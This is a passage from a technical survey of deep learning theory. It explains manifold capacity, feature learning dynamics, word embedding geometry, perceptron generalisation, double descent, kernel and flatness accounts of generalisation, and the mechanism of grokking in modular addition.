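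Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, made this account measurable with methods from statistical physics. They asked how many manifolds a layer of N neurons can hold if a hyperplane must separate them after each is randomly assigned to one of two groups. Large layers have a phase transition at α_c N manifolds, below which the separation almost always succeeds and above which it almost always fails. The capacity α_c is 2 if each object evokes a single unvarying pattern, but drops to 1/(D + ½) if each object's activity varies without limit in D dimensions. In the second case, a layer of 1,000 neurons could hold about 12 objects at D = 80 and about 49 at D = 20. For real manifolds, which have a limited extent, capacity depends on their effective dimension, their radius relative to the distance between their centres, and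 how strongly they are correlated.

Cohen and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using photographs of 50 kinds of object at a time. The manifolds' dimension fell from more than 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and their radius fell from 1.4 to 0.8. Photographs of one object were hardly more separable than random points in the pixels, but capacity in the last layers was about ten times the random level. An untrained copy of the network showed very little improvement, so most of the effect comes from training rather than the architecture.

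Enlarging the manifolds without changing their shape reduced capacity. Replacing each manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension barely changed capacity, which suggests that it depends mostly on these two properties. Balls with the dimension of the real manifolds but the radius the manifolds had in the pixels kept 90% of the capacity in early layers and 55% in the last, so the drop in dimension accounts for most of the capacity.

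Most of the gain in capacity comes in the last layers, and dimension even rises in intermediate ones, so the untangling is less gradual than the common account implies. A single operation often helps in one respect and hurts in another. ReLU tends to shrink the radius and reduce correlations, but it raises dimension. Pooling, which keeps only the largest activity in each small region of the image, lowers radius and dimension but usually strengthens correlations. The operations reliably help only in combination and with trained weights.

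These measurements describe the result of training without deriving it. Huang, in *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, names this as the main gap: there is no analytic theory of which properties of a network control the geometry, or of how learning reshapes it. His own group has solved one piece. Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Weakly-correlated synapses promote dimension reduction in deep neural networks*, considered a deep network with random weights and measured the dimension of each layer's activity by

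D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the activity along perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal variance give D = 2, and variances of 3 and 1 give D = 1.6.

In Zhou and Huang's model, the weights with which two neurons receive the same input are slightly correlated, as learning tends to make them. The correlation has to be of order r/√N, where r is a fixed number, or the equations for a large network are inconsistent. If d is the dimension of one layer divided by its number of neurons, then d in the next layer is given, in the simplest case, by

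1/d′ = 1/d + 1 + r².

If a layer has d = ½, the next has d = ⅓ when the synapses are uncorrelated and d = ¼ when r = 1. Correlated synapses thus reduce dimension faster. They also make the correlations between neurons' activities fall more slowly from layer to layer. Simulations of networks with 200 neurons per layer agreed closely with the theory, and deep networks trained with Hebbian rules showed its main features.

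Cohen and colleagues measured the dimension of the activity for one object, while Zhou and Huang measured it for all inputs together, and their random inputs contain no objects. Zhou and Huang's result therefore does not explain Cohen and colleagues'. Reducing the dimension of all the activity together could just as well push objects into one another. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) notes that manifolds are more likely to be separable when the whole space has more dimensions, so the useful combination is low-dimensional manifolds in a high-dimensional space.

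### Compression as an alternative account

Huang also discusses a description of good representations from information theory. According to the information bottleneck theory, a representation T of an input X with label Y should make

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

as small as possible. Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much the label matters. The network should discard whatever it can about the input and keep what it needs for the answer. With ten equally common classes, the answer takes only 3.3 bits, so almost everything in a photograph is dispensable.

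Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in 2017 that small networks learn in two phases, first fitting the labels and then compressing the input. Saxe and colleagues objected a year later that the compression depended on the type of neuron. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. If the inputs to such a neuron range from 0.5 to 1, a weight of 1 gives outputs from 0.46 to 0.76. A weight of 10 puts every output between 0.9999 and 1, so the neuron appears to have discarded the input when its activity is recorded to one decimal place. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 10 has outputs from 5 to 10, which enlarges the differences between inputs. Networks of ReLU neurons mostly showed no compression, yet they could generalise well.

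The objection is evidence against compression, measured in this way, as the general cause of good representations. It is still compatible with networks discarding irrelevant detail, as AlexNet does when its manifolds shrink. Simon and colleagues expect some version of the information account to hold but consider it incomplete until someone shows how training and architecture produce the compression.

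### Feature learning with nonlinear neurons

Chizat and colleagues' toy model left open why the student's neurons turn towards the teacher's. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer an answer for networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. They divide the neurons into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. Let r(x) be the part of the correct answer that the active neurons do not yet produce, and fᵢ(x) the output of dormant neuron i. The neuron's utility is

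Uᵢ = average over x of fᵢ(x) · r(x),

which is large when the neuron's output resembles the missing part.

Learning then alternates between two steps. During a plateau, each dormant neuron's weights turn in a direction that increases its utility and grow at a rate that depends on that utility. Because the weights are tiny, they turn much faster than they grow, and the neurons hardly affect one another. The second step begins when one neuron grows large enough to affect the output noticeably. The loss drops and all the active neurons readjust together, which changes the part of the target that the network has not yet fit. The remaining dormant neurons then start to turn towards that part.

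In a deep linear network, the part of the target not yet learned is a sum of modes, and the direction with the highest utility is the mode with the largest remaining singular value. The staircase-shaped loss curve that Saxe and colleagues described is therefore a special case of Kunin and colleagues' two-step method. Kunin and colleagues also matched the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in several other architectures, including a simplified transformer and a network that learns modular addition. They proved that the method agrees exactly with gradient descent only for an even simpler network, in which each input has its own separate path to the output. There is no general proof, and the method does not cover networks with many nonlinear layers or ordinary starting weights.

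### Deriving the geometry of words

For language, theorists have gone further and derived the shape of the representation from the statistics of text. Word2vec, a simple method from 2013, gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. These vectors famously allow arithmetic: king − man + woman lands close to queen. Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why. The starting point is the matrix

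M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)),

which compares how often words i and j occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, and that each attribute multiplies M by its own factor. The logarithm of M is then a sum with one term per attribute. In the simplest case, an attribute adds J if two words agree on it and subtracts J if they differ, and the vector of a word has one coordinate per attribute, equal to √J or −√J. With royalty first and maleness second, and J = 1 for both, king is (1, 1), man (−1, 1), woman (−1, −1) and queen (1, −1). The arithmetic works out exactly.

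This also explains why analogies are clearer in log M than in M itself. More surprisingly, the analogy between king and queen still holds if we remove every joint occurrence of the words involved from the text. The direction for maleness depends on all the words with that attribute, so the other pairs are enough to determine it.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the calendar. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. The strongest modes of a co-occurrence matrix with this pattern are a sine and a cosine, which together place the twelve months on a circle. Years have no such cycle and form a line. Large language models contain both shapes, and the circle persists even when the data contain no sentences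 that mention two months. Saxe and colleagues had already found that a deep linear network uses sines and cosines to represent items arranged in a ring.

The order of learning carries over less reliably. Karkada and others solved a close approximation of word2vec in 2025 and found that it, too, learns one direction at a time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the deep linear solution to a simplified model of next-token prediction. The model learns its strongest modes first when trained on squared error, but learns all its modes simultaneously when the squared error is suitably weighted. Language models normally use neither loss, so the order in which they learn needs a separate explanation.

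A direction for a concept is also rarely as clean as in the example of the king. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a linear network that sees red and blue squares and circles. They compare the direction from circle to square among red shapes with the same direction among blue ones. If the cosine of the angle between the two is 1, a classifier trained on red shapes can find the right direction for blue ones. After long training, the cosine approaches

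α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y measure, for the inputs and the targets, how strongly shape and colour interact relative to the effect of shape alone. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α is 0.33. If either is zero, the directions become parallel.

For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues proved that the directions are less aligned after each neuron's nonlinear function than before it. They also found that removing nonlinearities improved alignment in both the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, and helped simple classifiers transfer to new contexts. The toy model's prediction thus holds in large networks that weren't used to develop it. In macaques, alignment increases along the sequence of visual areas, although this doesn't show that the brain learns the way the model does.

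### Whether different networks converge

If representations reflect the statistics of the data, different networks trained on data from the same world should learn similar ones. Simon and colleagues cite Huh and others, who reported in 2024 that language models' representations become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. Huh's group suggested that networks are approaching a shared "Platonic" representation. Gröger and others found in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

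A deep linear network shows why measures of representational similarity can disagree. Suppose that two items have the hidden representations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so they look unrelated. If we double the first coordinate of every representation and halve the weights applied to it, the network's outputs stay the same, but the two representations become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their dot product is 3. A measure based on dot products therefore detects a change, while canonical correlation analysis does not, because it is unaffected by invertible linear transformations. Both results are correct, but a claim of convergence means little without a statement of which differences count.

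Saxe and colleagues proved that if two deep linear networks trained on the same data both solve the task with the smallest possible weights, they must have the same pattern of similarities between items, as measured by dot products. Training from small initial weights leads close to such a solution. Networks that start from large weights can give identical answers with quite different patterns of similarity, so convergence depends on how a network learns as well as on its training data.

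Patterns of similarity in high-level visual cortex are alike across people, and even between people and monkeys. Saxe and colleagues speculate that these brains, too, have found nearly minimal solutions in a common environment. If so, their theory predicts that a distinction twice as strong as another in the neural similarities should be four times as strong in behaviour. Some evidence shows that categories are more widely separated in behaviour than in neural activity, but the exact relation was untested when they wrote.

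## Generalisation in the perceptron and in linear regression

Older statistical theory holds that if a model can express only a few rules and one of them fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be an accident, so the rule should also work on new data. A model with more weights than examples can often fit any labels, so by this reasoning a good fit is little evidence that the model will generalise. Neural networks can fit even random labels, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) recall in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, yet networks of the same size often do well on new data when trained on real labels.

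Two models, a single neuron with binary weights and ordinary linear regression, are simple enough to show where the older reasoning falls short.

### A perceptron that learns from a teacher

A perceptron is a neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. In this model the teacher has N weights, each +1 or −1, and labels P random inputs. The student has weights of the same kind and has to reproduce all P labels. The order parameter is the overlap between student and teacher,

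R = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ wᵢ*,

where w* are the teacher's weights. The student's error rate on new inputs is

ε(R) = arccos(R)/π.

A student unrelated to the teacher has R = 0 and is wrong half the time. A student with 95% of its weights matching the teacher's has R = 0.9 and is still wrong 14% of the time.

There are 2^N possible students. For large N, the classical bound for a finite set of rules guarantees that any student that fits all the examples has an error of at most about (ln 2)/α, where α = P/N is the number of examples per weight. At α = 1.3 the bound is 53%, which is higher than the 50% error of random guessing. But at this α the teacher itself is typically the only student that fits all the examples, and its error is zero.

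Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (*Learning from examples in large neural networks*, 1990) found that the error of such a student can jump to zero instead of declining smoothly. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) puts the jump at α = 1.245, below which exponentially many students fit the examples.

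A rough count shows why there is a jump. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N s(R)), where

s(R) = −((1+R)/2) ln((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2) ln((1−R)/2).

Each of them agrees with the teacher on one example with probability 1 − ε(R), and on all of them with that probability to the power αN. The expected number that fit everything is therefore

exp(N [s(R) + α ln(1 − ε(R))]).

If the bracket is negative, almost certainly no student at that overlap fits the data. The bracket is always negative very close to the teacher, because changing a single weight changes the label of a fraction of about 0.64/√N of all inputs. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, a student with one wrong weight would make about 20 training errors, and its chance of making none is about two in a billion. A student that fits the data is therefore either identical to the teacher or at some distance from it. As α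 grows, the distant students that fit the data also disappear. In this count, the last of them have an overlap of about 0.7 with the teacher and disappear at α = 1.45. The true threshold is lower because a few unusual training sets, with very many solutions, inflate the average.

Continuous weights can approach the teacher's gradually. Sompolinsky and his co-authors found that the generalisation error of networks with such weights eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, provided the training error is a smooth function of the weights.

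The 1990 results relied on non-rigorous methods from physics. Baum and Lyuu soon proved, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, that the teacher is almost certainly the only solution at α = 2.0821. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the physicists' formula in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* and placed the jump at α = 1.249.

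### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

An algorithm may need more examples to find the teacher than are needed to determine it. Barbier and colleagues studied a message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly revises its estimate of each weight using the examples. It reaches perfect generalisation only above α = 1.493. With 10,000 weights, about 12,500 examples are enough to determine the teacher, but the algorithm needs about 14,900. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that does better between these two numbers. They tended to think that none exists, but nobody had proved it.

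The geometry of the solutions suggests why learning with binary weights is computationally hard. Huang and Kabashima calculated in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) that typical solutions are isolated, meaning that each differs from the nearest other solution in many weights. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time therefore has little information about whether it is near a solution.

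Several simple algorithms work well up to about one example per weight, although on this account learning should be hard at any α. Baldassi and colleagues took solutions that these algorithms had found and changed one weight at a time, keeping only changes that left every label correct. They could move far from the original solutions this way, because the algorithms had found solutions in large, dense clusters. The standard calculation misses these clusters because it counts all solutions equally and the clustered ones are exponentially rare. Clustered solutions also generalise better than typical ones.

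This model cannot have more weights than the teacher, so it does not address the original puzzle. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) removed the restriction in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*. Their student sees N random nonlinear mixtures of the teacher's inputs, and N can be arbitrarily large. They found two thresholds. With 1,000 examples, two per teacher weight, solutions first exist when the student has about 957 weights, but they are sharp: small changes to the weights spoil them. Wide regions full of solutions appear at about 1,104 weights. None of the algorithms tested in simulations found a solution below the second threshold.

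Sharp solutions remain the great majority even in much larger students, and they generalise worse than wide ones. Simulated annealing, a search method that samples typical solutions, can find sharp solutions in small systems, but its search time grows exponentially with system size. In this model, then, large networks generalise because practical algorithms find the rare wide solutions.

Baldassi and colleagues looked for signs of the same geometry in networks with five hidden layers, trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As soon as training succeeded, separate runs reached solutions that were far apart and already flat. The theory predicts this, but nobody can count the sharp solutions in such networks, so the test does not cover that part of the theory. Even for the perceptron, *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary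 perceptrons* (2025) lists as open whether there is a true gap between what is possible and what an efficient algorithm can do.

### Double descent in linear regression

Fitting a linear regression requires no hard search, so it isolates the effect of having too many parameters. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) assume that an output y is a weighted sum of D independent random inputs plus noise of variance σ². They fit n examples using only p of the D inputs. If p is smaller than n, least squares gives one best set of coefficients. If p is larger, infinitely many sets fit the examples perfectly, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu choose the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the same set.

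The expected error on new data, beyond the noise that no model can predict, has two parts. The fit turns some of the noise into wrong coefficients, which adds σ² times

p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2, and n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

In between, this part is infinite. The second part is a bias, which appears only when p exceeds n. It equals the squared size of the true coefficients of the p inputs times

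1 − n/p.

With n = 100 examples the factors are:

| Inputs p | Noise factor | Bias factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The error from noise rises steeply as p approaches n, then falls again past that point. Researchers call this double descent because in many models the error also falls at first, when p is small.

The peak comes from nearly redundant equations. Suppose two examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). If noise makes their outputs differ by 0.1, an exact fit needs a coefficient of 10 on the second input. When p is close to n, some combination of the examples is almost always nearly redundant in this way. With many more inputs, the fit can spread the same noise thinly over all of them. The bias arises because a hundred examples give information about the true coefficients along only 100 of the p directions, and the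 smallest solution puts zero along the others.

Inputs left out of the fit act as additional noise, so adding inputs can still help. Belkin and colleagues consider 40 examples and 100 inputs that are equally useful on average, with a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. With inputs chosen at random, their formula gives an expected squared error of 1.04 with no inputs, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38, 1.57 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100. If someone knows which inputs matter most and adds those first, the best model has fewer inputs than examples, as in the classical theory.

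Double descent is therefore a weaker result than it may seem. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, stresses that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. Belkin and colleagues note that the peak disappears with the right penalty on large coefficients. The model in the last row of the table misses 90% of the signal, so it has hardly generalised. To explain why very large models work, one has to drop the assumption that all inputs are equally strong.

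### The neural tangent kernel

Because a lazy network is a linear regression on fixed features, the same analysis applies to it, with p as the number of weights. If the output starts at zero and training minimises squared error in small steps until the fit is perfect, the prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y contains the training labels, K contains the neural tangent kernel values for every pair of training examples, and k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training example. The number of weights no longer appears, so the formula still applies to a network of infinite width.

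The kernel splits any target function into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how strongly the network's starting features express it. Simon and colleagues cite several groups who derived the expected test error from these eigenvalues. For large n, each pattern has a learnability

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with κ chosen so that Σᵢ Lᵢ = n,

and the expected squared error on new data is

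[Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²] · n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

where vᵢ² is the contribution of pattern i to the target's variance. With p equal eigenvalues, every L is n/p, and the formula gives back the regression result above.

Unequal eigenvalues change the outcome substantially. Take 100 examples, ten patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and let the target consist only of the strong ones. Then κ is about 0.11, and the strong patterns have a learnability of 0.90. The fit passes through every noisy label, yet it loses about 1% of the signal and adds about 10% to the noise. The weak patterns absorb most of the noise, but their small eigenvalues limit the error this causes on new data. If all 10,010 patterns were equally strong, the same 100 examples would recover only 1% of the signal.

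Simon and colleagues report that such predictions match experiments closely for networks in the lazy regime. For networks that learn features, the kernel theory often greatly overestimates the number of examples needed. This is because, in the kernel theory, the learnabilities of all patterns sum to the number of examples (Σᵢ Lᵢ = n), and patterns with equal eigenvalues have equal learnability. Suppose that the input has 100 dimensions and the target is the square of one unknown combination of them. If the inputs have no preferred direction, a standard network's kernel gives all of the roughly 5,000 quadratic patterns the same eigenvalue. With a thousand examples, each pattern's learnability is then at most 0.2. For cubic patterns, of which there are about 170,000, the limit is 0.006. A network that changes its features can align its neurons with the relevant direction and use its examples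 to learn patterns along it.

### Flat minima

For networks that do learn features, the most popular explanation is that training finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and that flat minima generalise. This resembles the explanation for the perceptron. One argument for the second claim is that the weights at a flat minimum can be stored with fewer decimal places, so the solution has a shorter description and is simpler in that sense.

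However, flatness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. For a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a that exactly fits one example with input 1, a common measure of sharpness is proportional to w² + a². This sum is 2 when w = a = 1 and about 100 when w = 10 and a = 0.1, although the network computes the same function in both cases. Such rescaling is impossible in the binary perceptron because its weights have a fixed size.

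In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) support part of the claim that flat solutions generalise. Rescaling can make any solution sharper, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. In the example, w² + a² cannot go below 2. They study two-layer networks with at least as many neurons as training examples, and targets that depend on a few directions of random inputs. One class of badly generalising solutions, whose neurons point in the wrong directions, stays sharper than the flattest solution under any rescaling, by a factor of order √n for ReLU neurons. If the labels have little noise and the network can approximate the target well, solutions close to the minimum sharpness generalise, but this is not guaranteed for solutions that are only fairly flat.

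Flatter minima do not always generalise better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs learning problems in which flat solutions fail and sharp ones generalise perfectly. Vardhan and colleagues respond that such constructions rely on special, discrete data. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that standard techniques for improving generalisation often led to sharper minima in practical image classifiers.

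The experiments of Fan and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they use ordinary data and a simple comparison. They trained some networks on a small part of a dataset of handwritten digits and others on much more of it. They then measured how far they could move each network's weights in 500 random directions before the loss on the small part alone passed a threshold. The networks trained on more data ended up in much smaller basins, yet they generalised far better. So the loss on the small dataset also had minima that generalise well, but they were sharp and training on that dataset did not find them. More data shrank the large basins faster than the small ones, which made the good solutions easier to reach.

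Fan and colleagues also trained networks on extra examples with wrong labels, and these networks ended up in small basins and generalised badly. Flatness is therefore a fair guide when comparing some solutions but misleading when comparing others. It is more useful for predicting which solutions training is likely to reach than for identifying the best ones.

### Simplicity bias

A rival explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions. A network with random weights will probably compute something simple, so training is more likely to find a simple rule than a complicated one that fits equally well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this bias is more basic than flatness, and that good solutions occupy a large volume of weight space because simple functions do. This explanation may not apply to every network, because most solutions of the binary perceptron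 generalise relatively poorly.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that the newer accounts have no proof linking simplicity to good predictions. Classical theory has a proof for fitting the data with a simple class of models, but the newer accounts apply the word "simple" to an individual model. A preference for simplicity helps if the true rule is simple in the same sense, and whether it is depends on the world. The same survey describes work by Teney and others, who trace this preference to ReLU neurons and find it nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

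Simplicity is also hard to define. The length of the shortest program that computes a function depends on the programming language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) tries to address this by showing that a preference for small weights acts as a strong preference for short programs. This links two kinds of simplicity but doesn't establish that the data favour either.

Theory closes much of this gap for lazy networks. In these networks, a simple pattern is one with a large kernel eigenvalue, and the error formula gives how much the error falls when the target consists of such patterns and rises when it does not. No formula of similar scope exists for networks that learn features.

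### Data from a different distribution

All these results assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. In linear regression with independent inputs, one can calculate what happens when they do not. If the true coefficients βⱼ stay the same but the variance of input j in the new data is sⱼ, the error beyond the noise is

Σⱼ sⱼ (βⱼ − β̂ⱼ)²,

where β̂ⱼ are the fitted coefficients. A mistake about an input matters in proportion to how much that input varies in the new data.

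A shift in the data can make otherwise harmless overfitting harmful. If each pattern in the example with ten strong and 10,000 weak patterns is an input, the coefficients with which the weak inputs absorb the noise have squares that sum to about 9σ². When the weak inputs have a variance of 0.001, these coefficients add only about 0.009σ² to the error. If the weak inputs vary as much as the strong ones in the new data, the same coefficients add about 9σ². Neither the training error nor a test on data similar to the training data would reveal this difference. A shift can also reduce the error if the new data vary mostly along directions that the fit has learned well.

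*Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* cites an analysis of kernel regression under such shifts but still lists the general problem as a challenge. With a fixed kernel, a shift changes only how much each error counts. In a network that learns features, the training data also determine which features it has, so it may lack a feature that was useless in training but is needed for the new data.

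## Sudden generalisation in networks that learn modular addition

Theorists have no general formula for how well a network that learns its own features will generalise, but they can examine the features a trained network has learned. They often use modular addition as the task. Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Hours on a clock add this way, so nine plus five is two modulo 12.

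*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes small transformers trained to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as modular addition. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97 got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only after almost a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking.

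The delay before generalisation depends strongly on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the equations, removing 1% of the data lengthened the time to generalisation by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

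### How a transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. They then worked out from its weights how it adds.

The network first turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p, and the frequency k is the number of full waves between 0 and p. The attention layer and the neurons then multiply these values to obtain

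cos w(a+b) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin w(a+b) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c the score

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos(wc) + sin w(a+b) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, so that w is 72°. The cosines of 3w and 4w are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives cos w(a+b) = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, and the second gives sin w(a+b) = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, or 2w, and the right answer is 2. The scores for all five possible answers, with k = 1 and k = 2, are:

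| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but modulo 113 its lead would be tiny, with the right answer scoring 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Adding these with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6.

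The evidence that the network computes this way comes mainly from removing parts of it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The output layer reads the neurons' activity along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

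Nanda and colleagues applied the same method to earlier points in training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies present (restricted loss) and the loss on the training data with only these five removed (excluded loss). Training had three stages. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the wave algorithm was forming even though test loss stayed flat. Then, up to about pass 14,000, the network lost its memorised solution and test loss suddenly dropped. The jump in accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual process. Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

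### Why training finds waves

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. If a neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), squaring it produces the useful term cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂), along with unwanted terms. Gromov gave each neuron random phases φ₁ and φ₂ and set the phase of its output weights to φ₁ + φ₂, so that across many neurons the useful terms add up and the unwanted ones largely cancel. Gradient descent found weights close to these.

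Modular multiplication is almost the same problem as modular addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives explicit network weights for multiplication and for sums of many terms, and proposes a rule for predicting which modular polynomials a two-layer network can learn.

The weights of a wave solution can be written out explicitly, but other solutions exist whose weights are not simple waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain the preference for waves by the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the example where that lead is smallest. With a very weak penalty on large weights, the solutions that minimise the penalised loss have the largest margin possible for the size of their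 weights.

A neuron in this network has three sets of weights: for a, for b and for the answer. Each frequency contributes to the average lead in proportion to the product of its strengths in the three sets, while the penalty limits the sum of the squares of all the neuron's strengths. Suppose this sum can be at most 1. If the neuron uses a single frequency, each strength can be 0.577, and the product is 0.192. If it divides the sum equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.408, and the two products add up to only 0.136. A neuron therefore contributes most to the average lead when it uses one frequency.

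Morwani and colleagues proved that every neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single frequency, and that the network as a whole uses every frequency at least once. The second result does not describe Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used only five of 56 frequencies. The theorem assumes neurons that square their input, training on all pairs of inputs, and an unusual weight penalty. With ReLU neurons and the standard penalty, the neurons came close to using a single frequency. The proof identifies the maximum-margin solution but does not show that gradient descent reaches it.

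Kunin and colleagues give a two-step account of training in which dormant neurons turn towards whatever the active neurons have not yet fit. For modular addition, this again favours a single frequency. They represented each number by a shifted copy of one template, which for p = 20 contained three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order, and the loss dropped each time. According to their theory, the minimum wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength.

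If each number has its own symbol, all waves are equally strong, so their strength can't explain the order. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the order to the random starting weights. When these weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently at first, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its phases closest to the right relation, outgrows the others in that neuron. In a network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23, all 11 frequencies appeared.

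These derivations describe the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the training data instead. For a fixed a, the table of answers is the list of possible values of b shifted by a places. Waves are the patterns that change only in phase under every such shift. The main terms of the gradient therefore act on each frequency separately while the weights are small. The same method predicted which frequencies appear when a network learns the logical operation XOR.

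*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the stepwise account to sequences of operations from any finite group, a set of reversible operations that can be combined. For example, the rotations and reflections of a triangle form a group in which the order of operations matters. Irreducible representations take the place of waves. These are the smallest systems of matrices that multiply in the same way as the operations combine. Two-layer networks learn them one at a time, with a bias towards small matrices that is stronger for longer sequences.

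Such networks also need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With neurons that raise their input to the power k, adding k numbers modulo 11 takes (k+1) · 2^(k−1) · 5 neurons, which is 30 for two numbers and 28,160 for ten. A recurrent network can avoid this growth by adding the numbers one at a time, which keeps its width constant. A deeper network can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, so that its widest layer grows only in proportion to the length. Marchetti and colleagues constructed suitable weights for both kinds of network. They did not prove that training produces these weights, although trained recurrent networks showed some of the expected structure.

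### Why generalisation comes late

Most of these derivations assume training on every possible input, which leaves nothing to generalise to. The delay needs a separate explanation.

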